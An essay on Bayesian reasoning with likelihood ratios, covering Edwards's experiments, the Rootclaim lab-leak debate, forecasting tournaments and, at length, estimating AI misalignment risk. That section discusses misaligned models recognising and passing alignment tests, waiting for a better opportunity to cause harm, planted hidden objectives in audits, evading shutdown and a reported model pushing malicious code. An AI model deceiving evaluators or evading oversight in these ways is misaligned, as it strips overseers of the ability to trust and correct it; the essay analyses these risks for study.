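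and the ratio drops to about 176. The 1% chance of a mix-up hardly changes the first number, but it makes the second about 50 times as large. Almost all the false positives now come from mix-ups, so a more precise test would barely help. Even if the test itself never gave a false positive, the ratio would be only about 179. To get stronger evidence, you would have to reduce the chance of a mix-up, for example by sending a fresh sample to another laboratory.

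People can also be too humble. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* by imagining 100 things that could stop the sun from rising tomorrow, such as an asteroid strike or aliens destroying the sun. Someone who refuses to be more than 99% sure that each one won't happen, and multiplies those probabilities, gives the sun a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of rising. An allowance for error should reflect how often that kind of source or reasoning has failed, and no formula gives that rate.

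### People judge, a machine multiplies

Even people who can judge single pieces of evidence have trouble combining them. Edwards and Lawrence Phillips showed people chips drawn from a bag that contained mostly blue or mostly red ones. Drawing 25 more blue chips than red could make it more than 99.99% probable that the bag was mostly blue, yet people estimated the probability at 80% to 90%. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several cards than to a single card that provides equally strong evidence.

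Edwards's solution, described in *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), was to have people estimate the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them. Edwards had reported a large test of this idea to the US Air Force in 1966. In the test, 34 student volunteers learned the history of an imaginary 1975 and then read sequences of 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. They compared each of five possible wars with continued peace, starting from odds of 5:1 in favour of peace. One group judged only the likelihood ratio of each report. The others kept a running judgment in their heads and stated it as odds, a probability, or a fair price for insurance against the war.

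All the groups largely agreed about which wars the reports made more likely, but not about how much. When the computer's multiplied ratios reached 99:1 in favour of a war, these were the typical judgments:

| Method | Odds of war | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios multiplied by computer | 99:1 | 99% |
| Running probability | 4.6:1 | 82% |
| Running odds | 4.0:1 | 80% |
| Insurance price | 1.9:1 | 66% |

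Edwards concluded that the computer extracted more certainty from the same reports. But the reports were invented and had no correct answer, so the ratio group may have been overconfident. The researchers had also made successive reports as unrelated as they could, which suits a method that assumes conditional independence. In a smaller experiment with correct answers, the multiplied ratios came much closer to them than people's own running odds did, though the ratios were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. In an earlier study by other researchers, with a more complicated task, multiplied ratios had done slightly worse than direct judgments.

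In a follow-up with 11 of the students, those who could see the running total while judging each report gave ratios closer to 1 than those who couldn't. Edwards suspected that the students who saw the total were adjusting their ratios to get the total they wanted. Anyone using the method on paper can guard against this by writing down all the ratios before multiplying any of them.

### The Rootclaim debate

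The most public test of the method was a debate about the origin of COVID-19. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, which multiplies likelihood ratios to answer disputed questions. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which was that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had passed from animals to people at a Wuhan market, took the bet. After about 15 hours of argument, the two judges decided in Miller's favour.

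Both debaters, both judges, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, each put numbers on the evidence. A reader's comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* lists the results as log odds, which convert as follows:

| Person | Role | Odds of a lab leak | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saar Wilf | Debater | 500:1 | 99.8% |
| Scott Alexander | Viewer | 1:16 | 6% |
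| Daniel Filan | Viewer | 1:25 | 4% |
| Will van Treuren | Judge | 1:320 | 0.3% |
| Eric Stansifer | Judge | 1:1,300 | 0.08% |
| Peter Miller | Debater | 1:5 × 10^20 | practically 0 |

The highest and lowest estimates are 23 powers of ten apart, but this overstates the disagreement because Miller's figure was a joke. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one in favour of a leak, before any allowance for human error, and Miller replied with an extreme figure of his own. Without Miller's estimate, the range is still a factor of about 600,000. The four people who weren't debating differ by a factor of about 80 on these figures, although Alexander's review gives 50. Either factor would be enough to turn an 80% chance into less than 20%.

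Much of the gap between the debaters came from their judgments about the market where the first known cases appeared, not from their arithmetic. Miller put the chance of the first cases appearing there at 1 in 10,000 if the virus had come from the laboratory. Wilf objected that this was only half of a likelihood ratio. The ratio would be 10,000:1 only if a natural outbreak was practically certain to show up at that market, and he put the chance of that below 3%. He also thought a crowded market had at least a 1% chance of hosting the first visible cluster after a leak. On his figures, the ratio is at most 3:1.

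Wilf and Miller also treated error differently. The virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect the airways and which its closest known relatives lack. Wilf said he could have put the chance that the site evolved naturally at one in a million, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his model. He believed the judges then compared this cautious figure with Miller's 1 in 10,000, which included no such allowance. The judges denied that their verdict rested solely on the calculations. Still, if only one side allows for error, that side's evidence will look weaker than it should.

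Miller's joke calculation had a different flaw. It multiplied the probabilities of about twenty unlikely steps as if the steps were independent. For example, there might be a 1 in 10 chance that scientists would choose an odd version of the cleavage site, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add an odd extra piece. Astral Codex Ten points out that the chance of both is 1 in 200 only if the choices are unrelated. Scientists deliberately testing unusual sites might well do both.

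Wilf suggested checking for extreme ratios that point in opposite directions. If one piece of evidence favours a leak by 10,000:1 and another favours a natural origin by 10,000:1, a very unlikely coincidence has occurred whichever is true. It is more likely that somebody has misjudged a ratio.

Alexander concluded that the method doesn't work on questions like this, because there is too much evidence and it is too hard to quantify. He admitted that ordinary reasoning may be no better. When two people are 99% sure of opposite answers, their odds also differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, but nobody notices because they haven't written the odds down. He proposed that Wilf train five people and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would convince a wide audience. Such a test would be fairer than the debate, which involved one question whose answer is still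 disputed.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid that difficulty because the outcomes eventually become known. Tetlock and Gardner note, in the passage Arbital quotes, that the best forecasters rarely calculate explicitly, so their success is not direct evidence for multiplying ratios. The evidence for teaching people about probability in general is better. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported on four years of tournaments in which some forecasters were randomly assigned a training module of less than an hour. The trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones, measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between each forecast and what happened.

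Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters in the same tournaments revised their estimates, using more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled ones tended to restate their first estimate or to make occasional large changes. This fits Galef's advice to update incrementally. But skilled forecasters also followed the news more closely and began with better estimates, so small updates may be partly a sign of skill rather than a cause of it.

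Neither study tested whether the odds form itself helps. The training taught people to update, but also to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. The comparison of updating styles didn't record whether anyone had thought in ratios. A direct test would teach two groups of forecasters the same other techniques, teach only one group the odds form, and compare their scores.

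## Applying the method to AI risk

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could take control from people or kill everyone. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no base rate, and nobody has a record of how often misaligned systems produce a given piece of evidence. Bayes' rule still holds, but people have to estimate both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio by judgment.

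### A model passes its alignment tests

Suppose a developer puts a new model through alignment tests, which give it chances to deceive, cheat or sabotage, and the model passes. The numbers here are invented. Before the tests, the developer sees a 20% chance that the model is seriously misaligned, which is odds of 1:4. An aligned model would pass 95% of the time and a misaligned one 30%. After a pass, the odds of misalignment are

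(1:4) × (30:95) = (30:380)

or about 7%.

But a misaligned model that can detect a test has a reason to behave well during it. If it would pass 85% of the time, the odds of misalignment after a pass are 85:380, and the probability falls only to 18%. A developer who doesn't know whether a misaligned model would detect the tests can average the two pass rates. If both cases are equally likely, the average pass rate is 57.5%, and the probability of misalignment after a pass is 13%. Running more tests of the same kind would add less evidence than it seems, since a model that detects one will probably detect the next.

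This problem affects models now in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests probably become more misleading over time. In the example's terms, the model passed again, but a misaligned model's chance of passing had risen from 30% towards 85%. A model's ability to recognize tests mainly makes a pass less informative. It is only weak evidence of misalignment on its own, because an aligned model can recognize a test too.

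XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophe from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely, but warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect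 a higher risk. A report that would be reassuring whether the risk was high or low has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

METR's confidence in March also rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Like the absence of sabotage in Earl Warren's case, this is evidence only to the extent that a misaligned model would have behaved differently. If a misaligned model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident by then, and an aligned one had practically none, the likelihood ratio for seeing no incident is 70:100, which lowers a 20% probability of misalignment to 15%. But a misaligned model that was waiting for a better opportunity would have been as unlikely to cause an incident as an aligned one.

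Researchers can measure one of the two probabilities in the ratio, the chance that a misaligned model passes an audit, by making a model misaligned on purpose. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Four attempts are far too few to give a rate, and a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Still, many such audits would give a better estimate of a misaligned model's pass rate than the 30% above, which is a guess.

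Developers usually make their case in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers four lines of evidence against severe hidden misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training processes the company used, and its alignment assessment. The report calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, and "very unlikely" overall. Combining the lines this way resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, and it is sound only if they don't share a weakness, such as relying on behaviour that the model might fake.

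Readers of such reports tend to be informal too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the report a "moderately positive update", provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it described, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Mowshowitz was right to compare the report with earlier expectations, but "moderately" could mean a wide range of likelihood ratios. A ratio of 2:1 in Anthropic's favour would lower a 20% estimate of the risk to 11%, while 1.2:1 would lower it only to 17%.

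In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their overall judgment. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. Bayes' rule gives another reason to publish the evidence. A verdict of "low risk" combines the evaluator's prior with the evidence, and a reader with a different prior can't separate the two.

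### You can't plan to become more worried

Before the tests in the first example, the developer can work out where each result would lead. A pass has a probability of 20% × 30% + 80% × 95% = 82%, and it lowers the probability of misalignment to 7.3%. A failure has a probability of 18%, and it raises the probability to 77.8%. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is

82% × 7.3% + 18% × 77.8% = 6% + 14% = 20%

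which is the prior. It has to be. The 6% is the chance that the model is misaligned and passes, and the 14% is the chance that it is misaligned and fails. Together they are the whole chance that it is misaligned. So if you expect that, on average, future evidence will make you more worried, you should be more worried already.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues that many people break this rule. When a more capable AI comes out, people who had dismissed the risk try it and become much more worried. That makes sense if they hadn't thought AI would improve so quickly, but if they expected the improvement, their earlier estimate should already have included it. Carlsmith says he has done the same, and he partly blames gut feeling, which responds more to a machine in front of you than to an argument that one is coming.

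Suppose someone says the risk of catastrophe is 2%. They are 80% sure that AI will improve dramatically within five years, and they admit that they would then put the risk at 10%. If it didn't improve, they would say 1%. Their estimate today should be

80% × 10% + 20% × 1% = 8.2%

They can keep the 2% only by changing one of the other numbers.

The rule applies to the average change, so the direction of a change can still be predictable. The developer above is 82% sure that the estimate will fall, but the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large. The rule also limits how often large rises should happen. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will be 50% or more next year, because 10% × 50% already accounts for the whole 5%. A person who becomes more alarmed after each of five releases may have been unlucky, but more likely they were ignoring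 something they already knew.

### Sharing evidence without reaching agreement

Two people can both follow the rule and still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one starts with odds of 1:4 on an AI catastrophe and the other with odds of 1:800, and both accept that a new discovery has a likelihood ratio of 10. The first goes from 20% to 71%, and the second from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap between their probabilities grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, but the gap between their log odds stays the same because both add log 10.

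Those starting points are close to the ones in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a March 2024 report by the Forecasting Research Institute. Specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely in a 2022 tournament, and the institute ran the project behind the report in April and May 2023 to find out why.

It recruited 22 people. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The "sceptical" group consisted of two specialists and nine superforecasters, who are forecasters with outstanding records. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical concerned participant put in 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe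 by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a difference of a factor of about 200 in odds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Rosenberg and colleagues later published this result in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The participants also looked for test events, things that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One was an evaluator such as METR finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To find the ratio that somebody gives such an event, divide their odds if it happens by their odds now:

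likelihood ratio = odds given the event / odds before the event

Here are some invented forecasts from two people who start at the groups' medians:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% |
| If the event happens | 43% | 0.36% |
| If it doesn't | 11% | 0.06% |

The concerned forecaster's odds would go from 1:4 to 3:4, and the sceptic's from about 1:830 to 1:277. Both would multiply their odds by 3, so they agree completely about how strong the evidence is. The sceptic may still look unwilling to listen, because the sceptic's probability rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, while the concerned forecaster's rises by 23 points.

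The institute expected one of its best test questions to close the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The groups can expect some narrowing, even though nobody should expect their own estimate to change on average, because they also disagree about how likely the event is. In the invented example, the concerned forecaster gives the event a 28% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. If the sceptic's 20% is right, the concerned forecaster will see the reassuring result more often than they expect, and their risk estimate will average 17.5% instead of 20%. Each person can therefore expect the other's estimate to move closer to their own.

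The study was small and chose people who disagreed, so it can't show what specialists in general believe. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, which suggests that many respondents don't have a firm prior.

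The two groups in the 2023 project were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause severe harm, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how soon things could go wrong and how badly, and no test event before 2030 is likely to settle that.

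### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give such estimates no weight. In their view, a probability can be trusted if it is based on similar past events, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, or on a theory precise enough to calculate from, as when an astronomer works out an asteroid's path from physics. They say forecasts of AI catastrophe have neither basis, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and putting a number on that judgment makes it look more rigorous than it is.

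A good record on other questions doesn't solve this, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. Saying 1% for events that happen once in 1,000 times adds, on average, only about 0.00008 to a forecaster's Brier score, the measure used in the forecasting tournaments. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds more than a hundred times as much. Someone could exaggerate every remote danger tenfold and still rank among the best forecasters in the world, but a tenfold error in the risk of extinction would matter enormously to a government.

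The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) replies that the essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, which Galef shares, a probability describes what a person knows, so it doesn't need a reference class. This answers the claim that the numbers are meaningless, but not the claim that they are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that a forecaster sincerely believes the risk is 20% and still ask why a government should act on that estimate.

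A better reply is that officials can't avoid judging the risk. If they decide against restricting AI, they are assuming that the danger is small enough to accept, and stating a probability at least lets others see and challenge that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictive policies are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. Their advice to choose policies that work across a range of estimates, and that help even if the danger is negligible, is easier to defend. But it doesn't help officials decide on a policy that would be justified if the risk were 5% but not if it were 0.1%.

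The objection applies more strongly to the prior than to the likelihood ratio. No experiment can establish whether the risk of catastrophe was 20% or 0.12% to begin with, but experiments can show how often a planted flaw escapes an audit, or how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognizes a test. People could therefore agree on some of the ratios even if they never agree on a prior.

### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

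Forecasts about what AI will be able to do are easier to check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Some were Todd's own, including two for a Forecasting Research Institute panel, where Todd expected faster progress than most.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
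| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems by October |

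Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI specialists underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. The errors are not independent, because several of them come from the faster trend that began in 2024.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its alarming speed, described a path to superhuman AI within about three years. Its predictions for 2025 came fairly close. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%.

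These results matter for Carlsmith's complaint because, if most people underestimated how fast AI would improve, some of the increase in worry since 2023 was a reasonable response to a surprise. That increase would be a mistake only for people who had expected the progress but left it out of their estimates.

The results are much weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, which depends at least on whether AI becomes powerful enough to cause one and whether it then does. Suppose a sceptic's 0.12% came from a 20% chance of such powerful AI this century and a 0.6% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. A concerned forecaster's 20% might come from 80% and 25%. If rapid progress then convinces both that powerful AI is certain, the sceptic's estimate rises to 0.6% and the concerned forecaster's to 25%. They now agree about everything that Todd's scoring could test, but their estimates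 still differ by a factor of about 40 because no benchmark or revenue figure measures whether people will keep control of the systems they build.

Accurate short-term forecasts also don't show whose estimate of the risk to trust. By September 2025, some questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That is a reason to discount their views on the pace of AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk.
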